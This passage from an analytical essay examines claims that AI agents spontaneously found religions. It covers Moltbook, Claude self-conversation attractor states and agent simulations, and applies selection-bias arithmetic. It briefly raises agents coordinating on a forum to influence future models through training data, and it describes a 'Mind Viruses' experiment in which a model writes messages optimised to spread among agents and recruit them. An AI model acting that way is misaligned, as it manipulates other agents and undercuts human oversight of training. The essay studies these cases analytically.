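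Posts and news stories can also have a slower effect, through training data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that agents might coordinate on Moltbook to influence future models, since companies will train models on what is there. Agents might influence future models even without coordinating. Alexander expected AI companies to think hard before training on the forum, but added that its contents could spread in other ways. One obvious way is through the hundreds of news articles about AI religions. A model trained on those articles would have learned that agents on a forum start churches. If it then started one, people would probably count it as a new case in the pattern, although it would be partly copied from the earlier cases.

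### How "some viral posts" became "the posts"

The correction to the story went through the same kind of selection. MIT Technology Review published its report on 6 February and called Moltbook "AI theater". Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the magazine claimed that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments. The magazine also claimed that people directed the bots that wrote other posts, and called this "more puppetry than autonomy".

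Some retellings kept the claim's limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook's Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*, for example, referred to "some" of the most widely shared material, despite its sweeping title. Business Today dropped the "some" in its 8 February headline, which described viral posts as "human-written, not AI". The article also quotes chief executive Gaurav Sen, who wrote on X that the magazine had confirmed that "posts on Moltbook were fake". Sen singled out the posts about "taking over humanity" as human-generated, but he also dismissed the whole site as a phishing website disguised by AI hype.

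NDTV used similar wording in its headline, *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots, Turn Out To Be Fake*. An AI-generated summary under the headline stated that the platform "had mostly human posts". The magazine's report was about viral comments, so it can't support a claim about the whole forum. The summary also dates Moltbook's launch to January 2024, two years too early.

Critics made equally broad claims without any help from a model. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, told its readers that "everything about Moltbook is hype." X user @KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots of himself telling his own bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity", and concluded that everything on the site was fake. His screenshots, which were themselves striking and made for X, prove that an owner can order such a post, but they don't show how many other owners did.

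Cobus Greyling, who works at a company that builds agent systems, overstated the case when he said in MIT Technology Review's report that nothing happens on Moltbook "without explicit human direction". People create the agents and give them their instructions, but the heartbeat existed so that an agent could visit the forum and post without an order for each post. An owner who sets up an agent and forgets about it is responsible for what it posts, but has hardly directed it explicitly. Platformer reasonably took the volume of writing as a sign that bots had produced much of it.

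Some articles also overstated Stewart's findings. Fortune (2026) accurately reported on 3 February that he had checked three screenshots about private communication. 9to5Mac printed his words but then concluded that the "most viral posts" in general were either fakes or the work of deliberately prompted bots. In ArtReview, Santiago Cortes wrote that the viral screenshots of agents creating "languages, religions and private communications" led back to people with AI businesses to promote. Stewart had not checked any screenshots about religion, and nobody had traced one to a business.

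Stewart was more careful than most of the people who used his findings. He told Huamani that Moltbook was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by people. He told Field that scheming by AI systems is a real concern, but that Moltbook was "just not a very clean experiment" for studying it.

Complex, a pop culture magazine, reported Li's conclusion that human input often drove the viral stories, including those about new faiths, and quoted the result that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. It then added that Stewart had made similar claims. The two don't independently confirm the same point, though the article makes it look as if they do. Stewart had traced the owners of accounts that talked about secret messages, while Li's evidence about the church came from the posting times of one account.

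## What do models write when nobody picks the topic or the transcript?

Moltbook is a poor place to find out what models write by themselves. Owners can prompt the agents, the agents read each other's posts, and most people saw only posts that somebody had picked. Researchers can avoid most of these problems in a laboratory by connecting two copies of a model, giving them no topic, letting them talk for a fixed number of turns, and counting what appears in every transcript.

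In these self-conversations, some models drift into spiritual language without anyone steering them. This is the best evidence that some spiritual language would appear even without human seeding and selection. But many models end up writing about other things, and hardly any of the conversations produce anything like a church.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known experiment is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic released alongside it in May 2025. The researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". They counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

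In 90–100% of conversations, the two copies soon discussed consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.

The word counts cover all 200 transcripts, so they don't depend on anyone's choice of examples. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, an average of 96 times, or about three times per turn. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "dance" in 99%. The om symbol, which is sacred in Hinduism, appeared in 32%.

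The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per transcript, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total, and 83.5% of transcripts had none. The average alone could therefore mislead readers into seeing a link to Spiralism.

Retellings tend to merge the stages of these conversations. Anthropic's figure of 90–100% refers to talk about consciousness, and for the spiritual themes the company says only "most". A forum post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, says that "~100%" of conversations reach bliss. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) likewise applies "upward of 90%" to the whole progression. (An attractor state is a kind of ending that conversations reach from many different starting points.) In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Fish recalled that "basically all" of the conversations he first looked at had ended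 in something like bliss, though he may have been describing an earlier batch.

When the researchers let the models end the conversation whenever they liked, the models typically stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually hadn't reached the bliss, the emoji or the silence. Much of the spiritual material therefore came after the point where the models would have ended the conversation if allowed to.

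In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander suggests that Claude has a bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss that is too slight to notice in a single reply. When two copies talk, the bias compounds because each one builds on the other's biased message. If every turn made the conversation 10% more spiritual, it would be about twice as spiritual after seven turns and 17 times as spiritual after 30. Compounding fits the early exits well, but it can't by itself explain why the bias is towards bliss rather than another topic.

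Claude also entered the bliss state in automated safety tests that gave it a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One conversation began with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." In one respect these tests are better evidence than the open-ended conversations, because the tester was trying to elicit quite different behavior.

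### Newer Claude models

Anthropic later compared several generations of Claude in the same way and published the results in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, prompted with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The researchers sorted the conversations by topic and by how they ended.

In the comparison, a spiritual bliss ending is a long sequence of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations this way, but no model from the 4.5 generation onward did. At most the three oldest of the nine Claude models named showed this pattern. Zero cases in 200 conversations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so a newer model might still do it occasionally.

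The 32% isn't directly comparable with the "most" reported for Opus 4. The newer description depends heavily on style, so a quiet exchange about cosmic unity would fit the older description but might not fit the newer one.

The change in topics may also be smaller than it looks. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's or Mythos Preview's. But half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty about its own experience. Typically, one copy opens by asking the other what its experience is like right now and telling it not to give a rehearsed answer. Another researcher might well have classified many of these conversations as being about consciousness.

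Astral Codex Ten used the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how much religion a Moltbook agent could found. That model belongs to the first generation without bliss endings. If the Church of Molt's founding agent ran on it or a similar model, the church can't simply be the bliss state with crustacean imagery added.

### Where other models end up

In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), aryaj, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had models from several companies talk to themselves for 30 turns. They gave each model five open-ended prompts, and each model's endings were roughly consistent across prompts. The table combines some of their results with those from Anthropic's two system cards.

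| Model | Conversations | Topic | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 200 | Consciousness (90–100%) | Cosmic unity or collective consciousness (most) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | Consciousness (72%) | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200 | Consciousness most common | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 | Not stated | Exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
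| Claude Mythos Preview | 200 | Uncertainty about its experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | Engineering and systems | Endless refinement of its designs |
| OLMo 3 | 5 | Varied | No consistent ending, some repeated goodbyes |

GPT-5.2's habit was as strong as Claude's but not at all mystical. When the researchers forbade it to design frameworks or write code, it still offered a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When they asked it to talk about climbing, the two copies ended up repeating to each other that gym grades are local. With both the ban and the climbing topic, the copies didn't get stuck in that loop, but they analyzed a slipping foot like an engineering failure.

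Some of the other endings were closer to religion. The researchers describe one as "techno-spiritual jazz" followed by a farewell ceremony that can't stop. The escalation can also be playful. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, that began with the nature of consciousness and escalated to "consciousness giggling at itself".

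OLMo is useful because its developers also release unfinished versions from different stages of training. The early versions mostly repeated stock assistant phrases word for word. Late in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers, four out of five conversations turned into what the researchers call "pure zen", with short lines about listening, waiting and being.

This doesn't fit well with the researchers' tentative theory that long conversations push models back towards the habits they had before they learned to be assistants. If that fully explained the results, the zen should have been strongest early on. But five conversations per version are too few to conclude much, and aryaj said in the comments that they hadn't run many.

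Ko and Geiping tested more systematically whether each model has its own ending. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns, converted each reply into a list of numbers and compared the final replies. Their separation score is the average squared distance between one model's endings and those of the closest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's endings. They interpret a score above 1 as a sign that the two models' endings are separate.

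But that average distance already includes the first model's spread, so the score can never fall below 1. Two models with completely overlapping, equally spread endings would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Ko and Geiping got better evidence by repeating selected debates with three random seeds, which led to similar endings. The models also drifted apart when both copies had neutral roles. Because the topics were assigned, the study can't show how often models turn to religion, but it supports the idea that the ending depends on the model as well as the prompt.

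### Is an open-ended prompt a seed?

The prompt "You have complete freedom" doesn't mention God, so it isn't seeding in the sense used here, but it isn't neutral either. When two models have no task, the obvious thing they have in common is that they are both AIs. The published Opus 4 transcripts open with that subject, which leads easily to consciousness.

Even the background instruction may affect what models write. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were two AIs. The reported instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", wouldn't have told them that, so the reader suspected that those conversations had used a different one.

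Another reader tried the same setup with two copies of GPT-4o, the model that Alexander links to Spiralism, and they wrote at length about stakeholder engagement in education. The reader also posted a conversation between GPT-4o and Fi, a "spiral persona" running on the same model. GPT-4o had no persona instructions of its own and no access to Fi's, but it soon wrote of "breath against breath where no lungs are required, only reverence". If these two examples are typical, GPT-4o will continue a mystical conversation but won't start one unprompted.

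Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, found something similar with DeepSeek V3, whose end states depended considerably on the conversations Bricknell fed in. About 20% of those conversations were close to pornographic, and they produced a "sensual / embodied" group of endings. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such group when Bricknell repeated the exercise, so the model mattered too.

But the prompt can't be the whole explanation for Claude. In the 2026 comparison, Anthropic used the same kind of prompt for every model, yet Opus 4.1 ended in bliss about a third of the time and the newer models never did. The difference almost certainly comes from the models, and therefore from their training. Anthropic says it didn't intentionally train Claude Opus 4 to behave this way, but training can produce habits that a company didn't intend.

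The 13% in the safety tests is also evidence that the prompt isn't the only cause, since those conversations started with other subjects. But the tests are an imperfect control because they were automated, and Claude was probably talking to another model there too.

### Themes before and after selection

Self-conversations leave selection out. An experiment in *Mind Viruses* puts it back in and measures what it adds.

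The researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write messages meant to spread an idea from agent to agent. An automated process tested the messages, kept those that spread best and had Kimi write variations on them. The winning messages were full of talk about consciousness, persistence and resonance, even when the idea was whale conservation or a cryptocurrency advert.

To test whether these themes came from selection, the researchers had Kimi write ten new messages for each idea and didn't select among them. They then repeated this with a reworded request that had fewer hints. For example, they called the agent's settings file system.md instead of SOUL.md and no longer mentioned that the agents' memory is wiped between sessions. Claude checked all the messages for six themes.

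| Theme | Fresh, reworded request | Fresh, original request | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |
| Resonance, waves, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Fake technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |

Selection added only three percentage points to the consciousness theme, while rewording the request to remove the most obvious hints cut it by 43 points, to 53%. The theme was already there before selection, and much of it came from how people had asked. Part of it also comes from the task because, as the researchers note, the category includes persistence, and a message that has to survive a memory wipe will naturally talk about surviving. But 53% is still a lot for a request without the most obvious hints.

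The unity theme is the closest to the cosmic unity in Claude's conversations, and selection cut it from 50% to 14%. Kimi apparently wrote readily about a great convergence, but this didn't help a message spread. The other models the researchers tried as the writer produced similar themes, except for Llama 3.3.

We can't use this comparison to measure how much people distort the picture when they choose screenshots. The automated process rewarded messages that persuaded other agents, whereas people on X reward posts that amuse or alarm them. A person had also prompted the fresh messages by asking for something contagious.

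### From spiritual language to a religion

The bliss transcripts that Anthropic published have no named faith and no tenets. But the two participants already agreed and had nobody to convert, so the setup could hardly have produced a church. A model on a forum has an audience, and the same tendency might lead it further toward a religion there.

aryaj and colleagues tried a small version of this by building a test from Moltbook's main prompts and some of its posts. After 20 turns, the Claude agents were calling their thread "a small monument to the cosmos learning to think symphonically". That is spiritual language, but they still hadn't founded anything, and the Moltbook material had given them a push.

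A conversation between Claude Sonnet and Grok came much closer. They invented a color called "synchroil", the color of mutual recognition between AIs, and wrote a five-clause covenant to honor it. They performed a "rite of encoding" and wrote a text in which they asked any intelligence reading it to take a vow. If devotion to a color can be a faith, this probably counts as religion-making, because it had a name, a doctrine, a rite and an invitation to strangers. The two closed with "Synchroil rests" after Claude pointed out that they were stuck in a loop.

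It is a great example, but only one, and the researchers chose it because it was odd. They don't say how many conversations between different models produced nothing similar. It also involved a recent Claude model and a partner from another company, so the absence of bliss when newer Claudes talk to themselves may not extend to their conversations with other companies' models.

*Mind Viruses* offers a possible reason why mystical talk might turn into recruitment. The researchers compared two open models' internal activity on messages with the recurring themes and on plain versions of the same messages. The difference resembled the models' internal patterns for characters such as "oracle" and "echo" and, in one model, "prophet". When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the models contacted other agents more often. So mystical language may itself make a model more likely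 to try to recruit others. But the researchers warn that the themed messages may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, which could explain the result.

Models can also invent a mythology without asking anyone to believe it. According to Anthropic, when a user sent Claude Mythos Preview nothing but "hi" over and over, it replied with long serial stories. One had a rotating cast of pilgrims and a Transcendence ceremony just before the fiftieth message, and another had a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. The model often invited the user to say "hi" again, but the stories were plainly entertainment.

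Agents with ordinary jobs sometimes drift in the same direction. Anthropic had an agent named Claudius run a vending machine and created an overseer, Cash, to keep it on task. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the company says staff would "sometimes wake up" to find that the two had chatted all night and spiralled into "eternal transcendence". Nobody had told these agents to explore freely, so the anecdote is more interesting than another open-ended test. But "sometimes" is too vague to give a rate, and an all-night chat about stock levels would have been much less likely to reach a blog.

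Alexander's own agent wrote comments on Moltbook that resembled those of other agents. This is weaker evidence, because it was a single agent replying to other agents' posts and Alexander compared the comments by eye. The agent had been debugging a mod for him, including some "monastery religion fixes", so its context already contained religious words. Yet the comment it later discussed with him was about the gap between sessions, and there is no sign that it preached.

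Alexander's sweeping claim about idle AIs founding religions goes well beyond what the self-conversation studies show. He bases it partly on Spiralism, whose core he describes as "extremely vague flowery poetry" about flames and awakening, and he takes Moltbook as proof that AIs can do this without a human partner. Most of this evidence is spiritual language. The same Astral Codex Ten post also describes agents who told the others that religion was a trap and that they should get on with shipping software. GPT-5.2 resembles those agents. There is good support for a narrower claim, that some models start to sound like mystics when they have to keep talking to each other.

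### What laboratories choose to publish

Counting every transcript prevents selection within an experiment, but researchers still choose which experiments to run and which results to write up. The largest counts here all come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. The Opus 4 study appeared in a chapter on model welfare, the question of whether a model might have experiences that matter morally, so its researchers had good reason to pay attention to talk of consciousness. If a company's model had kept refining checklists instead, the company might not have named the habit or written several pages about it.

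This is less of a worry for Opus 4 than it might be. Anthropic says it saw no other comparable state in the model, and it published the 13% from the safety tests as well as the more dramatic figures.

Anthropic also publishes some outputs that it openly chose for their quality. The Mythos Preview card includes staff's "favorite quotes" from a bot on the company's internal chat. Two of them are koans, the short riddles used in Zen Buddhism, and Anthropic notes above each that a staff member had asked for a koan. If someone quoted only the bot's replies, the model would seem to have taken up Zen on its own.

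## How much recurrence could selection produce by itself?

A church on a forum as large as Moltbook is weak evidence about what language models tend to do. When agents write hundreds of thousands of posts, even a very rare event will probably happen once, and people will probably share it. Two small calculations show how much selection could produce in this way. Some of their inputs are assumptions, so they don't show how much it did produce.

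### One religion among 226,938 posts

If each post has the same small chance, p, of starting a religion that nobody asked for, and posts don't affect each other, then the chance that none of N posts starts one is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given post starts a religion. If a weak tendency means 1 in 100,000, that many posts would produce about 2.3 religions on average, with a 90% chance of at least one. If a strong tendency means 1 in 1,000, at least one religion is practically certain.

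A religion appearing on Moltbook is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the strong tendency as under the weak one. With this likelihood ratio, someone who initially thought the two tendencies equally likely should raise their probability for the strong one from 50% to about 53%.

Real posts affect each other, since agents read and copy them, but counting agents instead of posts gives a similar answer. If each of the 55,932 agents in Li's data had a 1 in 25,000 chance of founding a religion, the chance of at least one religion would be 89%.

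Zhang and colleagues counted 50 boards about religion among roughly 137,500 posts, or one for every 2,750. The weak tendency would have produced about 1.4 boards and the strong one about 138, so neither assumption fits. The 50 may include boards that owners ordered or that agents copied from each other, so the unprompted rate was probably lower than 1 in 2,750.

The same formula applies to owners. If each of Moltbook's roughly 17,000 owners had a 1 in 5,000 chance of telling an agent to start a religion, there was a 97% chance that at least one did. A church on the forum would then be close to certain even if no model had any tendency to invent one.

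### How attention enlarges a small share

Suppose agents write 1,000 posts, 5 of them religious, and people are 100 times as likely to share a religious post as any other. The 5 religious posts then get as much attention as 500 ordinary ones. Since the other 995 posts are shared at the ordinary rate, religion makes up 500 / 1,495 of what people see, or about a third, although it is only 0.5% of what agents wrote.

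If a share f of posts is religious and each gets k times as much attention as any other post, religion's share of what people see is fk / (fk + 1 − f).

| Religious share of all posts | 10 times the attention | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

The shares in the left column are roughly in line with the estimates for Moltbook, but nobody has measured the multiplier for religious posts. The closest figure is from Li, who found that posts matching the suggestions in SKILL.md averaged 38.2 upvotes, 4.9 times the 7.7 average for other posts. With that multiplier, a 0.5% share would grow to only 2.4%.

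A post goes through several rounds of selection before it reaches a newspaper, and the effects multiply. If voters, people who repost screenshots, and reporters each favored religious posts by a factor of 4.9, the combined factor would be about 118.

Attention on Moltbook was uneven enough for multipliers of this size. Ayan found that the top 1% of authors received 56.8% of all comments, or about 130 times as many per author as the rest. This doesn't show that religious authors were in the top 1%. The ratio was also bound to be large, because the top 1% was defined as the authors who received the most comments.

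As the top row of the table shows, selection can magnify a rate but can't raise it from zero. If no agent had ever posted about a lobster god, there would have been no post to screenshot. Someone could have faked a screenshot, but then a person would have invented the religion. Selection therefore can't fully explain why the Church of Molt's founding post exists. Seeding could, because an owner can put a religion on a forum whose models would never have come up with one.

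### Why a list of AI religions can't show a pattern

People who call AI religions a recurring pattern usually mean that they appear in one agent community after another. The attention formula applies to communities too. If 2% of communities produced a religion, and reporters were 100 times as likely to cover those communities as the others, two-thirds of the agent communities in the news would have produced a religion.

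Social scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome you want to explain. Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for labor repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared in this larger set, because slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often.

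Geddes writes that studying only the successes yields "only half the information needed". Scott Alexander's claim about AIs "unyoked from human tasks" has the same gap. Idle agents founded the religions on his list, but we can learn little from that without knowing how many idle agents founded nothing.

Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler (2021), in *Thinking Clearly with Data*, make the point with an invented town where 500 people fall ill, all of whom drank tap water the day before. The 9,500 healthy residents drank it too. They add that people in some professions, such as doctors, rarely see the healthy residents. Reporters are in a similar position, since readers will tell them about a lobster church but not about a forum where agents compared backup scripts.

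Choosing agent communities by fame, without considering religion, does little to reduce selection bias. Geddes found that labor repression seemed to go with growth among East Asian countries, but East Asia was the fastest-growing region, so choosing countries by region was close to choosing them by growth. Similarly, having a religion helps make an agent community famous, so a list of famous communities will include too many that have one.

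Lists of AI mystics also have this problem. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* describes Leilan, a Japanese video game character whom ChatGPT portrayed as a mother goddess, and mentions other AI personalities that produced similar mystical content. Such a list shows that chatbots can write this material when someone talks to them for long enough. Measuring how readily they do it would require counting all the video game characters that nobody turned into a goddess.

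### Agent communities with no reported religion

At least two long-running experiments could supply the missing half. In AI Village, agents from several companies share a chat room, and each has its own computer. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* says it has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* gives its duration as 435 days, compared with 48 hours for Smallville, a well-known earlier simulation.

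The agents usually get a new goal each Monday, such as organizing an event or competing to sell merchandise. Sometimes they can do whatever they like, and these periods come close to the idleness in Alexander's claim. The organizers typically send an opening message and one to four more during the week.

AI Digest, which runs the project, has published summaries of six free periods between May and October 2025, with about 64 hours of running time in total. The agents wrote a 160-sentence science fiction epic, repaired a browser, played a cyberpunk role-playing game, collected environmental data and made generative art. They also spent a lot of time documenting software bugs that were probably their own mistakes. No religion appears in the summaries.

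Claude Opus 4, the model that drifted into spiritual bliss when it talked to a copy of itself, was there for four of the six. In its last free week in the village, it played the number puzzle 2048 and celebrated its first 128 tile. This suggests the bliss depends a good deal on the model having nothing to do except talk to a copy of itself.

The summaries could have missed something religious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, with a warning that they might contain mistakes, and Binksmith says that the organizers can report only a fraction of what the agents do. Until August 2025, visitors could message the agents, who narrowly resisted one visitor pushing an esoteric productivity framework. Still, the organizers want to see what culture emerges, and the highlights they publish would probably have included a church if the agents had founded one. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts,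 so researchers can check.

The other candidate is a set of five simulated towns, which *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four of the towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. All the agents could write core beliefs into a permanent "soul", and the prompt for one of them, the community anchor, included the instruction "Create rituals, traditions, and shared meaning".

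That is a mild seed for a religion, yet Akkil and colleagues describe no founded religion. Their results do include constitutions, arson and the death of every agent in two towns. The prompts also called scientific exploration "the richest calling", which may have steered agents toward research instead.

The five towns produced 920 public posts. Under the strong tendency of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one religion among them would be 60%, against 0.9% under the weak tendency. If the logs really contain none, that result is about 2.5 times as likely under the weak tendency as under the strong one. A small community without a religion can therefore be stronger evidence than a huge forum with one, which gave a ratio of only 1.1. Finding none also wouldn't be surprising at the Moltbook rate of one religious board per 2,750 posts, which gives a 72% chance of that result.

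This comparison assumes that posts in a simulated town are like posts on Moltbook. It also leaves out everything the agents said aloud, which would give them more chances to start a religion. Akkil and colleagues weren't looking for religions, but they have released the logs, and someone who searched them for religions might find one.

Anyone who searches these records has to decide what counts. In the mixed town, the three surviving agents expected a new member named Lux, who never appeared. They passed a welcome protocol and a law to preserve the town's founding history, and published a letter titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything". A reporter could easily turn this into a story about agents waiting for a messiah, although the agents explained in the letter that a fourth agent would make the group more resistant to faulty members.

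In a similar example from AI Village, AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 added 44 "fragments" to a joint project and then stopped. The other agents decided that the silence was "intentional architecture". Nobody named a faith or asked anyone to join, although the agents' interpretation is easy to read as theology.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns that arguments about bias can get stuck on disagreements about how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. Both problems apply here. If Lux counts as a messiah, almost any talkative group of agents will have a religion, and we will learn little about a group from knowing that it has one. Religions will look extremely rare if customer-service bots count as agent communities, but Alexander's claim was only about AIs without human tasks.

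### Are the cases independent?

Even a complete list of AI religions would be misleading if some of them caused others. Emergence and the Church of Molt shared a forum, so one could have influenced the other. A second lobster faith there would hardly have been an independent discovery, since nearly all the agents ran the same lobster-branded software.

A more recent case, the Cult of the Signal, looks independent because it arose in a different place, SpaceMolt, an online space game for AI agents that opened in February 2026. SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) says the developers added a quest about an ancient relic and a mysterious signal. The quest required 20 players to accept it at some point, but some agents decided that all 20 had to gather at once, and a group called the Cult of the Signal treated the gathering as a religious event.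 When the developers adjusted the game's rules, the cult interpreted the update as "The Galactic Re-Alignment".

This probably counts as making a religion, though it happened in a game where agents are supposed to play characters. Gizmodo's *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* notes that owners can act as "observers and coaches", so the religion may have been less spontaneous than the headline suggests. The developers had also supplied a relic, a signal and a secret that three governments had kept for 40 years, so the agents didn't need much imagination to invent a cult.

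This case is also closely linked to earlier ones. According to PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*, the game's creator, Ian Langworth, took inspiration from watching Moltbook. The cult formed before the quest's story was written or around the same time, which made the story seem prophetic to players. The developers think one copy of Claude was writing the quest while another was founding the cult, and both came up with similar ideas. If they are right, this is good evidence that Claude has favorite themes, but the two copies don't count as independent sources. Claude also helped write the developers' post about the cult.

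The cult was also one of 86 factions in a game with over 272,000 chat messages. If each message had the weak tendency's 1 in 100,000 chance of founding a religion, there would be a 93% chance of at least one. Under the weak tendency, Moltbook and SpaceMolt would both have a religion about 84% of the time, so finding one in each favors the strong tendency by a ratio of only 1.2, even if the two cases are independent.

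The table adds the Cult of the Signal and Project Sid to the five usual cases.

| Case | Did someone document seeding? | Did people pick it because of the outcome? | Is the denominator known? | Is it independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church of Molt | No, the owner's instructions are private | Yes | Partly, from archives of the forum | No, it shared a forum with Emergence |
| Emergence | No | Yes | Partly, from the same archives | No, it met the Church of Molt |
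| Spiralism | Partly, users helped to spread it | Yes | No | Partly, but users copied each other |
| Truth Terminal | Yes, in its training data | Yes | No | No, it learned from earlier chatbot conversations |
| Claude's self-conversations | No religious prompt, but an open-ended one | No, researchers counted every transcript | Yes, 200 per model | Mostly, but Claude appears in other cases |
| Project Sid | Yes, experimenters appointed priests | Yes | Partly | Mostly, but its religion already existed |
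| Cult of the Signal | Partly, developers wrote the quest | Yes | Partly, 86 factions | No, Moltbook inspired the game |

Claude's self-conversations do best on these four questions, but they mostly produced spiritual language rather than religions.

Cases that share causes provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Under a standard formula, n cases with an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Seven cases with an assumed correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 7 / 4, or fewer than two, independent cases. The true correlation might be lower, but the list still shouldn't count as seven separate observations.

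Future cases may be even harder to separate, since later models may have read about the Church of Molt in training.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

A good test would be to run 100 simulated towns like those of Akkil and colleagues, half without the instruction to create rituals, and search every log using the same definition of a religion. If agents founded religions at the Moltbook rate, 100 towns that posted as much as the original five would produce about seven religions, so a much smaller experiment might find none.

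If seeding is the main cause, most of the religions should appear in the towns that kept the order. On an open forum, their doctrines should match what owners put in SOUL.md or gave their agents to read. The number of religions should also rise with the number of owners, even if the number of posts stays the same.

If the models have their own tendency to start religions, religions should still appear after researchers keep people out and remove the instruction to start one. The rate at which religions appear should change when researchers swap one model for another and change nothing else. Longer runs should produce more religions, since every post is another chance to start one.

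Selection doesn't change how many of the 100 towns start a religion. It would make religion's share grow at each step from the full archive to screenshots to headlines. This overrepresentation would shrink or disappear for anyone who read randomly chosen logs.

Selection also implies that other minor subjects recur just as often without anyone listing them. Ayan's Moltbook data offer some support for this. Religion is in the same leftover group as food, sports and quantum physics, but the posts about food have not made headlines.
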